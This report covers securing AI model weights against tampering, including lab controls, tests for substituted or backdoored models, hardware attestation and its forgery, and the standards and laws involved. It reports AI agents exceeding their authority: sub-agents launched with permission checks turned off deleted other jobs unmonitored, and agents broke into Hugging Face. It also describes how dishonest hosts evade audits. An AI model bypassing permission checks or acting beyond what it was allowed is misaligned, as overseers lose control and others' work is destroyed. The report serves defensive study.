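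When a developer hosts its model on a third-party cloud, whoever runs the building and the storage service may be able to get around the developer's permissions. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) therefore lists requirements for partners that host its models, including multi-party code review, integrity verification, audit logs and approval controls for model deployments. For its deployments in other countries, OpenAI promises that nobody will gain access without its direct approval, and it reviews new deployments in advance. Both companies still rely on the host to follow the rules. Holding the encryption keys outside the host's systems reduces that reliance, but the host's hardware must still decrypt the weights to run the model.

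### What the laboratories say they do

Anthropic has published the most detailed account of two-party approval. An employee who needs access to model weights has to log in with a physical security key, give a justification and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. Anthropic introduced this in May 2025 as one of more than 100 new controls. Others require extra reviews and cryptographically signed changes for the code repositories that hold weights and security infrastructure. The company also uses its model Claude to help review routine code changes.

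In August 2026, Anthropic reported that it had reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that contain weights. It had also set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default and required internal services to verify each other's identity. About 150 product engineers had temporarily moved to work on security, reliability and privacy.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists encryption, multi-factor login, approval by several people, detailed logs and continuous monitoring as controls for unreleased weights. OpenAI runs models in isolated environments with restricted outgoing traffic by default. Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure* summarises an earlier OpenAI post that also mentions multi-party approval for changes to research infrastructure. That control bears more directly on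 who can write or promote a checkpoint.

The 2025 version of Google's Frontier Safety Framework recommends stronger security for the weights of more capable models, mainly to prevent theft. Google also describes Binary Authorization for Borg, an internal system for its computing clusters in general, though that description concerns software rather than model weights. Before a program runs, the system checks that its code and configuration were reviewed, so that an employee can't put unreviewed software into production alone.

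Many of these measures protect against theft much better than against alteration:

| Measure | Effect on theft | Effect on alteration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Limits on outgoing data | Slow it down and help detect it | Almost none |
| Encryption in storage | Makes a stolen file useless without the key | Little, unless the encryption is authenticated |
| Two-party approval to read weights | Strong | Indirect, since an attacker who can study the weights can plan better changes |
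| Two-party approval to promote | None | Strong |
| Write-once storage | None | Protects saved checkpoints |
| Fewer accounts with standing access | Fewer credentials to steal | The same, if the accounts could write |

The model in the *BadEngram* experiment takes up 352 GB at 16 bits per weight, so limiting outgoing data to 136 kB per second would delay its theft by 30 days. The altered weights take up only about 66 MB, and an attacker could bring them in at the same speed in eight minutes. Even that delay assumes a limit on incoming data, since a limit on outgoing data wouldn't apply to them.

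Public guidance also tends to emphasise theft over tampering. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a set of recommendations from an American research organisation, warns that altered weights can degrade a model or enable targeted attacks. However, the threats it lists for each of its six controls for deployed weights include theft but no category for tampering.

Anthropic has begun to treat modification of its models' weights as a danger separate from theft. *Previous goals*, an archive of Anthropic's safety plans, warns that very sophisticated attackers might one day modify its models after training, either to sabotage the company's work or to make the models serve the attackers' goals. The company has since built a prototype that checks whether outputs come from a particular set of weights. In a June 2026 policy proposal, Anthropic (2026) included both theft and malicious modification of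 weights in its definition of a critical safety incident.

### How much of this anyone else has checked

Nearly all of this information comes from the companies themselves, and some of it is incomplete. According to rud.is, Anthropic's August 2026 report lists ten controls on its weights, but the public version redacts caveats on six of them without identifying which six. Two-party approval is among the ten, so an outsider can't tell whether it has important exceptions.

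Anthropic's 2025 protections did not cover "sophisticated insiders", which it defined as people who have persistent access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. An outsider would most want to steal these employees' credentials. The August 2026 report also excludes sophisticated insiders and nation states that use previously unknown flaws, and Anthropic says no leading developer can yet withstand them.

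OpenAI and Anthropic both report SOC 2 Type II audits, in which outside auditors examine whether a company's controls worked over a period, and certification to ISO 27001, a standard for managing information security. These are better evidence than a blog post, but the companies don't say in their public descriptions whether an auditor tried to promote an altered checkpoint.

Specialist reviews have examined related subjects. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed two versions of Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage (METR, 2026). According to rud.is, a METR employee also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has fixed. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust that helps oversee Anthropic could have requested an external review of the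 August report but did not.

Thiergart informally estimated in May 2025 that most leading laboratories were only approaching the level of security needed to defend against advanced cybercriminals and insiders. She based the estimate on her own dealings with the industry, and it predates the changes that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in 2026.

### Insiders, and AI agents that hold credentials

An insider already has some of the permissions that an outsider would have to steal. In October 2024, ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent company, confirmed that it had dismissed an intern that August for maliciously interfering with model training in a research project. ByteDance said that its commercial products were unaffected and that rumours of damage involving more than 8,000 GPUs were greatly exaggerated. If that account is right, the harm was limited to research. An outsider with the intern's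 login could have done the same, and good controls on promoting models to production would not have prevented the wasted training.

AI agents are now in a similar position to the intern, because laboratories use them to write code and run experiments, which requires credentials for research systems. Someone who gets malicious instructions into an agent's input may be able to use those credentials without stealing them, and an agent can also do damage by mistake.

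rud.is describes an example from Anthropic's August report. An employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started sub-agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of these deleted a large number of other jobs. Neither the employee's AI use nor the sub-agents were covered by Anthropic's automated monitoring, and staff found out only because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the sub-agent meant to delete only its own jobs but has no record that would confirm this. It says that controls added since then would very likely have blocked the bypass.

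According to the same report, one monitor examined 25% of consequential tool calls from common coding agents but only 0.2% of most other internal traffic involving tools. Later in August, Anthropic said it had extended monitoring to most other internal uses of its leading models as agents. It also restricts the most autonomous agents with isolated environments or classifiers that check their actions, and it automatically reviews infrastructure code before changes take effect. By January 2027, it aims to keep central records of all its critical development work and have AI search them for suspicious behaviour by human and AI insiders.

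OpenAI tightened its rules after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused inference in its research clusters for runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed each type of work before letting it resume. Model-written code must now run in stronger isolation. OpenAI has also reduced standing privileges and designed its network controls so that one compromised program can't by itself reach the internet or other internal networks.

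For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI also monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools. It aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the work if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the inference being monitored.

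Those delays are short for a human investigation, but an agent could overwrite a file in seconds, so monitoring can't replace a permission that blocks the write. Neither OpenAI's August post nor Anthropic's states whether an agent may hold a credential that writes to a production checkpoint store, or whether an agent's approval can count as one of the two that a promotion requires.

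## How an outsider can check which weights are being served

Customers see only the model's replies, not the operator's permissions or promotion records. Suppose the company with the HR assistant now pays a hosting firm to run an open-weight model with 70 billion weights. If the host serves a compressed copy, a smaller model or a copy that an intruder has altered, most of the assistant's answers about parental leave will still look fine.

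Some sellers appear to save on GPUs by substituting cheaper models. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) tested 24 endpoints of "shadow APIs", third-party services that claim to sell access to well-known models. The researchers sent each endpoint a set of questions and compared the answers with a database of known models' answers. Eleven endpoints failed this check and another three deviated substantially. At two of the services, the model sold as GPT-5 gave answers closer to those of GLM-4 or DeepSeek-V3, which are cheaper open models.

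### Why unchanged weights can give different replies

Asking the same question twice is a poor test, because a server normally picks tokens with some randomness. Replies can differ even under greedy decoding, in which the server always takes the most probable token. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which 1,000 greedy runs of one prompt on the same model produced 80 different replies.

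The cause is the rounding of 16-bit numbers to steps of about 0.001 near 1, which makes the order of an addition matter:

(1 + 0.0004) + 0.0004 = 1

1 + (0.0004 + 0.0004) ≈ 1.001

A GPU adds up thousands of products for each value it computes, and the order of addition can change the result. That order depends on the type of GPU, the software and how many requests the server is processing together, so other customers' traffic can affect the result. In models that send each token to a few specialised parts, called experts, the other requests can even affect which experts a token reaches. When two tokens are nearly tied, even a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the reply then diverges.

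In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) compared greedy replies from several hosts with those from their own copies of two open models. Over 100 questions, the outputs never matched exactly.

An operator can remove this noise by fixing the order of the additions, as long as the hardware and software also stay the same. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a less restrictive method. The server generates text as usual, replays the latest tokens under fixed conditions, and releases them to the user only if the two versions agree. Until hosts commonly offer something like this, anyone testing a model has to distinguish altered weights from harmless noise.

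### Comparing samples of replies

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat the problem as a statistical comparison. The tester sends 25 prompts to the host, collects about ten replies to each, and does the same with a trusted copy of the model. For any two replies to the same prompt, the tester counts the positions at which they have the same token. The test statistic is

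D = (average matches within the trusted sample) + (average matches within the host's sample) − 2 × (average matches between the samples)

If pairs within each sample agree on 12 tokens on average but pairs across the samples agree on only 9, D is 12 + 12 − 18 = 6. For identical models, D should be close to 0. To find out how large D gets by chance, the researchers drew both samples from the trusted model 1,000 times. They set the threshold so that only 5% of these same-model comparisons would be flagged.

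At that false-alarm rate, the test detected compressed and watermarked models a median of 77.4% of the time. It was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. After a model was fine-tuned for one pass over 1,000 programming examples, the test detected the change more than half the time from the model's continuations of unrelated Wikipedia text.

Gao and colleagues then audited 31 commercial endpoints that served Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, with a false-alarm rate of 1% per test. They flagged 11, and each audit cost less than $1. A flag means that the replies differ from those of Meta's published weights, but compression, a watermark or a wrongly applied setting could each be the reason. (Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints passed every test. The paper discloses this and says the company did not see the results before publication.)

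A dishonest host can defeat the test. When Cai and colleagues took 20% of replies from a compressed model and 80% from the real one, the test did no better than chance. On smaller models it rarely detected 8-bit compression even without mixing, a much worse result than Gao and colleagues' median suggests. A host could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the real model. Other approaches did even worse. Classifiers trained to distinguish compressed models' text from the originals' were right about 50% of the time, and asking a model what it is identifies its family at best.

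*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a test that needs only one reply per prompt from the host. The tester uses a trusted copy of the model to generate many replies to the same prompt, typically 100, and ranks the host's reply among them by probability. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely, so ranks that cluster at one end across prompts suggest a substitution.

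Nobody outside the developer has a trusted copy of a closed model, but a customer can compare the model with its own earlier behaviour. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, repeatedly request a single token and average the log probabilities the API reports for the possible tokens. This can detect a change as small as one step of fine-tuning, at a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. The method in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) also relies on the first token but does not need the API to report probabilities. Both methods detect only changes made after the customer's first measurement, and neither can distinguish an intruder's change from a scheduled update or a new system prompt.

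### Recomputing the tokens

A tester who has the weights can check the host's choices token by token. In the method of Karvonen and colleagues, the host and the tester use the same random seed, a number from which software generates a repeatable series of random values. Many inference servers pick the token i with the highest value of

zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T gᵢ

where ℓᵢ is the model's score for the token, T is the temperature (which sets how much randomness to add) and gᵢ is a random value from the seed. Suppose T = 1 and the scores for "yes" and "no" are 2.0 and 1.5. If the seed gives 0.3 for "yes" and 1.1 for "no", the totals are 2.3 and 2.6, and the server should write "no". A host that wrote "yes" is off by 0.3. The tester runs the whole finished reply through the trusted copy in one pass and averages these gaps over many tokens.

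With honest hosts, more than 98% of tokens match exactly. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the method separated models with 4-bit weights from honest ones almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Detecting a subtler change, an 8-bit key-value cache, took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. For one of the three models, the method failed to detect a rise in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 when the tester had to allow for different kinds of GPU.

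The tester's sampling software must also closely match the host's. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) gives the example of Ollama, a program for running models, which can skip the random draw when only one token is left to choose from. If the tester's software makes the draw anyway, the two programs will use different random numbers for later tokens. Customers of open-weight hosts can avoid needing the seed by requesting greedy decoding, but for a closed model only the developer or an auditor with a copy of the weights can run this check.

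### How many prompts a test needs

The arithmetic of a staged rollout applies to test prompts too. If an alteration changes 1% of answers in a way the tester would recognise, the chance of seeing at least one changed answer in n independent prompts is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

If an alteration changes 1% of a model's answers, a tester has a 63% chance of seeing at least one changed answer with 100 prompts and a 95% chance with 299. If the alteration changes only 0.1% of answers, the tester needs 2,995 prompts for the same 95% chance. These figures assume that the test prompts resemble the ones the alteration affects.

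A backdoor with a secret trigger violates that assumption. On prompts without the trigger, the share of visibly changed answers can be zero, in which case the chance of detection is zero for any n. Guessing the trigger is also impractical, since the one in *BadEngram* was among about 176 million possible triggers in the same format.

Training in a backdoor usually shifts the model's probabilities on ordinary text slightly, so the more sensitive tests may still detect it. A customer who tracks log probabilities might notice the shift, but would learn only that something had changed. An attacker who controls the server can avoid even this by leaving the original weights in place and sending only requests that contain the trigger to a second model. An auditor who recomputes a random sample of real conversations has a better chance of catching this than one who sends test prompts, because the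 attacker has to use the trigger at some point. However, a single use among millions of requests would probably escape the sample.

### Attestation, step by step

Attestation avoids the search for triggers because it provides evidence about the software and files on the machine. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected area whose memory the host's own administrators can't read or alter. On current servers this is usually a confidential virtual machine, built on Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP technology. A check works roughly as follows:

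1. The operator publishes hashes of the software it has approved.
2. As the virtual machine starts, the hardware and firmware hash the operating system, the start-up settings and other components, and store the results in protected registers. Engineers call this measuring the software.
3. The customer's program sends a nonce, a random number that it uses only once.
4. The processor signs a report that contains the measurements, with a key held in the hardware. The nonce in the evidence shows that it is not a recording of an earlier check.
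5. The customer's program checks that the signature traces back to the chip's manufacturer and that the measurements match the published hashes.
6. If everything matches, the program encrypts the request with a key that the evidence ties to that machine.

Cohere's *Verifying Your Deployment* describes a commercial service of this kind. A program on the customer's side runs the check for every session and sends nothing if the check fails. On AMD machines, the program examines the evidence directly. On Intel machines, it accepts a token from Intel's verification service that is valid for a few minutes. Cohere also shows a green shield in its app but warns customers not to treat it as proof, because nothing ties the display to their connection.

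The report does not automatically cover the weights, because the server loads them after the machine has started. Tinfoil (2026), a hosting company, therefore puts a short value computed from the weights into the start-up settings, which the processor measures. To compute this value, Tinfoil splits the weight files into 4 KB blocks, hashes each block, then hashes the hashes in groups until only one is left, the root hash. For 140 GB of weights, that takes about 34 million blocks and four rounds of grouping. Whenever the inference server reads a block from disk, the operating system checks the block against the root hash and returns an error if a single bit differs.

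The hashes add 0.8% to storage, and loading from a fast disk takes about 80% longer. Anyone can download the same open model and compute the root hash for comparison. If the weights are private, customers can at least check that the hash stays the same from day to day. The checks stop once the weights are in GPU memory, so they would not detect a bit flipped there. This is the company's own account of its product, though it has published the code.

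### What NVIDIA's and Apple's systems attest

The protection extends to the model only if the GPU also has a confidential mode, which NVIDIA introduced with its H100 generation. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), the H100 encrypts data on its way between processor and GPU but not in the GPU's memory or on the direct links between GPUs. The newer Blackwell generation adds encryption for both. When Cai and colleagues served a model with 8 billion weights on one H100, confidential mode reduced throughput by about 3% with 64 simultaneous requests and by about 15% with one.

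The evidence is still incomplete for large models, which need several GPUs. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) found that a customer on a Blackwell B300 system could verify the processor and the GPUs' confidential mode, but not the program that manages the connections between GPUs or that program's routing tables.

| System | What its evidence covers | Are the weights measured? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NVIDIA GPU report | Hardware configuration, firmware, driver microcode, run-time state | Not listed |
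| Cohere's encrypted service | Firmware, operating system, approved containers, GPU | Not listed as an item |
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | The software that each server runs | Not mentioned in Apple's 2026 announcement |
| Tinfoil | Firmware, system image, start-up settings | Yes, through the root hash |

Private Cloud Compute handles Apple Intelligence requests too demanding for a phone or laptop. In the 2024 announcement quoted by Willison (2024), Apple promised that its devices would send data only to servers that could attest to running publicly listed software, and that it would record each release in a log nobody could edit undetected. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes extending the system to NVIDIA GPUs and Intel processors in Google's data centres. For components that could leak users' data, Apple requires attestation from at least two independent vendors' hardware,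 and it keeps a ledger of every machine in the Google fleet.

Apple designed the system mainly to keep users' data private. The weights may well be part of what it measures, for example inside a signed software image, but the announcement doesn't establish that. Cohere's evidence doesn't establish it either, because it covers a read-only file system that might or might not contain the model.

Attestation can also protect a developer's weights from a host. In NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, the key service checks evidence from the processor, GPU and software before it unlocks an encrypted checkpoint. A customer still has to trust the developer's choice of weights.

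### How attackers can forge the evidence

Hardware attestation depends on the signing keys staying inside the chips. In October 2025, researchers from Purdue University and Georgia Tech disclosed TEE.fail, an attack in which the attacker places a device between a server's processor and its memory and records the encrypted traffic. According to SecurityWeek, the recordings let the attacker extract keys from Intel's and AMD's systems. The attacker can then run a model with no protection and still pass NVIDIA's attestation. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, puts the cost of the equipment below $1,000.

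Intel (2025) responded that its technology is not meant to prevent physical attacks of this type. An intruder on the internet can't carry one out, but the hosting firm, which the HR company wants to check, has physical access to the servers. Apple's hardware ledger and second vendor make such a forgery harder. With a small host, the customer has little beyond the host's assurance that nobody has opened the machines.

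*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) presents a software-only attack on AMD's EPYC Milan processors that needs no physical access and extracts the seed used to derive their attestation keys.

### Proofs of inference

A zero-knowledge proof could let an outsider check the weights without trusting the hardware. The operator publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the weights as a hash does. It then sends each reply with a proof that the output came from those weights, without revealing them. If someone later added a backdoor, the changed weights would not match the commitment, even if nobody had used the trigger.

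The obstacle is the time needed to produce a proof. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an established system, zkLLM, on a model with 7 billion weights. One proof took 388 seconds to produce and 2.4 seconds to check. Karvonen and colleagues repeat an estimate that proving a 2,000-token reply from a 13-billion-weight model would take about 18 days. That estimate is probably too pessimistic because it assumes a separate proof for every token, while one pass over the finished text computes the probabilities at every position.

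Newer systems are faster. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which is mainly about proving how a model was trained, reports taking 131 seconds to prove a 512-token pass through a model with 13 billion weights, counting only the operations its proof covers. *NanoZK* (2026) splits the proof by layer so that many machines can work on it in parallel, though it gives proof sizes only for small models. Two minutes of proving for a reply that takes seconds to generate is far too slow for every request, but could be acceptable for an occasional audit.

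*Towards Verifiable AI* proposes a check that takes less computation, in which the operator commits to all the intermediate values of a run and then reveals those along a path through the network. The commitment takes 5.8 milliseconds and the check takes 12.4 milliseconds. The proof is about 3.4 MB, compared with 183 kB for zkLLM. Because the proof exposes only part of the computation, a single check could miss an alteration elsewhere.

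### What customers of the large APIs can check

A customer using a closed model mostly has to rely on the model's name. With a dated name, unlike a looser one, the provider promises to keep serving one particular release. But the name doesn't give the customer a hash to compare, and if an intruder altered the weights, the server would keep responding under the same name.

A fixed version also doesn't guarantee fixed behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues describe a bug in Anthropic's inference service that for weeks kept the server from choosing the most likely tokens, so some English prompts got replies containing Thai or Chinese characters. A dated model name could not have prevented this, because the fault was in how the service picked tokens.

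The large providers also differ in how much they let customers measure. In March 2025, according to Cai and colleagues, OpenAI's API could return log probabilities for the 20 most likely tokens and Google's Vertex AI for five, while Anthropic's returned none. Providers can withdraw such features, and several restricted a related one after researchers used it to infer information about closed models.

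OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not appear to give customers of their ordinary APIs an attestation report that covers the weights. Anthropic has published a paper on confidential inference, and its prototype for checking that outputs come from a particular set of weights could eventually let outsiders check this. For now, a customer can send the same few hundred prompts to a dated model version every week, with the same settings, and ask the provider for an explanation if the replies shift.

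## What security standards and laws require

Customers of a closed model can't inspect its weights, so they depend on what standards and laws require of the operator. Much of the guidance about weights grew out of concern about theft. Many controls against theft also help against alteration, but an operator can fully comply with a rule about theft without ever checking that its servers have loaded the right weights.

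The standards are voluntary. The laws are binding, but they mostly let developers choose their own security measures.

### RAND's five security levels

Several of the standards use a scale that RAND (2024) introduced in a report on preventing the theft of model weights. RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies, and listed ways to reach the weights, which it calls attack vectors. It included a vector if the researchers found evidence of its use in a real attack, most of the experts who commented thought it likely to emerge, or several experts vouched for cases that are not public.

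RAND's report lists 38 attack vectors, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. RAND estimated how feasible each vector was for different classes of attacker, from opportunistic criminals to well-resourced nation states. It then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each with a benchmark set of measures.

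The 2024 report covers only "theft, copying, or mimicry" of weights, though RAND acknowledges that a model's integrity matters too. Two of the report's assumptions would have to change before anyone could apply the levels to alteration. RAND expects theft to be relatively easy to monitor because a frontier model takes up terabytes, but the *BadEngram* backdoor needed only about 66 MB of altered weights. RAND also sees no value in securing individual copies of a model once its developer has published the weights, which makes sense for theft because anyone can download the model. But if the company with the HR assistant runs an open-weight model on its own server, an intruder who alters that copy changes the answers its staff get.

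RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (August 2026) proposes 262 controls adapted from SP 800-53, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) catalogue of security and privacy controls. They address 31 attack vectors that RAND considers highly feasible, and a developer should be able to introduce them step by step within six to 12 months. SL3 is meant to withstand organised cybercrime and insiders, and Thiergart thought in 2025 that most leading laboratories were only approaching it.

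RAND's summary of SL3 does not separate controls against theft from controls against alteration. Some of the 262 controls probably protect integrity, because SP 800-53 has a family of controls for it. A developer worried about alteration should still look for those controls by name rather than assume that SL3 includes them.

### Integrity checks in RAND's lifecycle guide

RAND's lifecycle guide, *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026), deals with alteration more directly. It is written for developers of any kind of AI system, so its advice also applies to the HR company's server.

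The guide's page on deployment lists the six controls mentioned earlier and includes theft, but not tampering, among the threats. RAND's full list, in an appendix, has 19 controls for weights, including two integrity checks: verifying the weights regularly, and using hashes, checksums and digital signatures. An operator using only the deployment page would encrypt the weights and restrict access to them, but might never compute a hash.

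The full list also focuses on theft. RAND names model theft as a threat for 16 of the 19 controls. It names model manipulation only for the two integrity checks, and model poisoning only for those checks and two of the encryption controls. RAND lists theft among the threats that backups address, which is odd because backups help against alteration but give a thief one more copy to steal.

### The draft standard for Security Level 5

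*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) includes integrity among its aims from the start. Version 0.1 was published in March 2026 for the task force that Thiergart co-leads. Security staff from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed, but this does not mean that either company endorses the text. The draft assumes an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. The task force wants laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so.

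Under the draft, a laboratory keeps its most sensitive models on a network with no outside connections. Inside that network, "weight enclaves" hold the machines that work with the weights directly. Several of the rules would make alteration harder:

- Two people must approve operations on the weights, and at least one must be a custodian with the highest clearance.
- Only tested and signed code may run in an enclave, and nobody may write code interactively there.
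- Accelerators must reject unsigned firmware and code, and must be able to prove what firmware they started with.
- Data from outside must wait in a separate area until it passes a screening for poisoned content.

Thiergart and colleagues admit that the best available screening can't stop a sophisticated attacker. Their chapter on integrity requires checks on firmware and code but doesn't require a hash or signature for the weight files. Later versions may add this requirement, since this one covers only measures that take years to prepare, and they expect later versions to build on existing high-security standards.

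A developer can also choose how much of the physical protection to build. The draft bases its building requirements on US rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence. Which of those rules apply depends on whether the developer is worried only about theft or also about sabotage. The developer's own chief security officer or site manager certifies the building, and the draft lists whether self-certification gives meaningful assurance as an open question.

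The SL5 network contains no publicly accessible systems, which is the main limit for a deployed model. Thiergart and colleagues have in mind a laboratory that uses its best model internally, mainly to automate AI research. The model that answers the HR company's questions over the internet could not run on that network.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes SL5 facilities for running trained models, designed to protect against dangers that include manipulation as well as theft. The design divides the system into strictly separated parts and uses data diodes, which let data pass in only one direction. RAND thinks these centres can be built with existing technology. It recommends them for national security and emergency response, but few ordinary chatbots would justify the cost.

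### NIST's unfinished overlays

NIST is working on overlays for AI, which are selections of SP 800-53 controls adapted to particular kinds of system. It plans five, including one for organisations that use or adapt a language model and one for AI developers. The overlays are meant to protect confidentiality, integrity and availability, and NIST lists model weights among the components they cover. They could therefore address the alteration of weights as fully as their theft.

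Progress has been slow. NIST published a concept paper in August 2025 and, according to a NIST project page, aimed to issue a first public draft early in fiscal year 2026, which began that October. In January 2026 it released only an outline, which covered predictive AI such as software that assesses loan applications. That month, NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* still listed the control mapping for AI developers as "resources pending".

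NIST's project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, listed no public draft when NIST updated it on October 20, 2026. In that update, NIST announced the project's new name, which it adopted because an executive order of September 29 had told federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Even finished overlays would not bind private companies, which may adopt whichever suggestions they like.

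### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to developers who train a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, counting any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A common rule of thumb puts the training of a language model at about six operations per weight per token. For a model with 70 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens, that gives

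6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴

This is about a sixteenth of the threshold, so the law covers only developers of much larger models. Covered developers with annual revenue above $500 million count as large frontier developers and have the most duties.

*Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) requires a large frontier developer to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it protects "unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer" by insiders or outsiders. The law prescribes no particular control, but the developer must comply with its own framework and may not make materially false statements about doing so. For example, if the framework requires two people to approve every new checkpoint, the developer would break the law by quietly dropping that step.

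The law defines "model weight" but not "unreleased". On one reading, weights are unreleased until the developer publishes them, so the weights behind a closed chatbot would count even if millions of people use it. On the other, the word refers to models that the public can't use yet, so the duty would end at launch, when an alteration would begin to affect customers.

The first reading seems better. The law uses a separate word, "deploy", for making a model available to others, so legislators could have written "undeployed" if they had meant that. The first reading also fits the word "transfer" better, because copying remains a danger until the developer publishes the weights. But the text is ambiguous, and a cautious developer would cover its deployed models too. On either reading, the duty doesn't protect the HR company's copy of an open-weight model.

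A frontier developer of any size must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. The duty to report covers both released and unreleased weights, but unauthorised modification of a frontier model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury".

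Suppose an intruder plants a backdoor in a deployed model and uses it to collect customers' passwords for three weeks. The weights clause would not require a report, because nobody was physically hurt. Another clause covers harm from a catastrophic risk, but the law defines that as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The developer probably would not have to tell the state about the episode.

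The Office of Emergency Services reviews the incident reports, and the attorney general can seek civil penalties. *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) also requires the office to send the governor and legislature an anonymised summary every year from 2027. The law protects employees who report violations. But it does not require an outside audit of how a developer secures its weights, and developers may redact details from their frameworks to protect their cybersecurity. If they do, they must describe the kind of information they removed and keep the original for five years.

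### New York's RAISE Act

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee these developers.

*California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes SB 53 as mirroring the New York bill, which was still pending at the time. New York's duties on weights are therefore probably similar to California's. But a small difference in wording could decide whether they include modification or apply to deployed models, so a framework written for California may not satisfy New York's law.

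### The EU's AI Act and Code of Practice

Of these laws, the EU's AI Act addresses alteration most clearly. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to withstand attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, they must also include measures against poisoned training data and poisoned pre-trained components. Software that ranks job applicants is generally high-risk, but an assistant that only answers questions about parental leave is unlikely to be.

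The duty falls on the provider, the company that puts the system on the market. Most providers of high-risk systems assess their own compliance, and national authorities can investigate afterwards. Article 15 does not apply yet.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model is in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Providers must ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure, according to *Article 55*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the text. They must also report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

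The cybersecurity duty in Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers deployed models. *Recital 114*, an explanatory note at the start of the Act, applies the duty whether the provider offers the model by itself or as part of a product. Article 55 does not mention altered weights, but cybersecurity normally includes integrity, and protection would be hard to call adequate if an intruder could replace the model.

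Providers can demonstrate compliance by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, summarises the aim of the code's security measures as preventing unauthorised releases, access or theft throughout a model's life. That covers an intruder who gains unauthorised access and overwrites a checkpoint, but not someone who poisons a model through thumbs-up ratings, because the operator allows users to rate answers.

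### How the rules compare

The table covers the standards and laws in turn. "Deployed models" means models that answer requests from the public.

| Rule | Theft | Alteration | Deployed models | Independent audit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RAND's 2024 report | Yes | No | Yes, unless the weights are public | Voluntary framework |
| RAND's SL3 controls | Yes | Probably some controls | Probably | Voluntary framework |
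| RAND's lifecycle guide | Yes | Yes, in the full list | Yes | Voluntary guide |
| SL5 draft | Yes | Yes | No, internal use only | Buildings certified by the company itself |
| NIST overlays | Planned | Planned | Planned | Optional, no draft yet |
| SB 53 | Yes | Yes | Depends on "unreleased"; incident reports cover them | Not required |
| RAISE Act | Probably | Probably | Probably as in SB 53 | State office oversees developers |
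| AI Act, Article 15 | Yes | Yes | Yes, in high-risk systems | Only for some systems |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Yes | Implied | Yes | Not required for security |

Most of the binding rules do not apply to the HR company's own server. A company that downloads a 70-billion-weight model and runs it unchanged has not trained a frontier model, and its assistant is probably not high-risk. General duties to protect staff data may apply, but these laws do not require the company to check the model's hash.

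### Prescribed controls or the developer's choice

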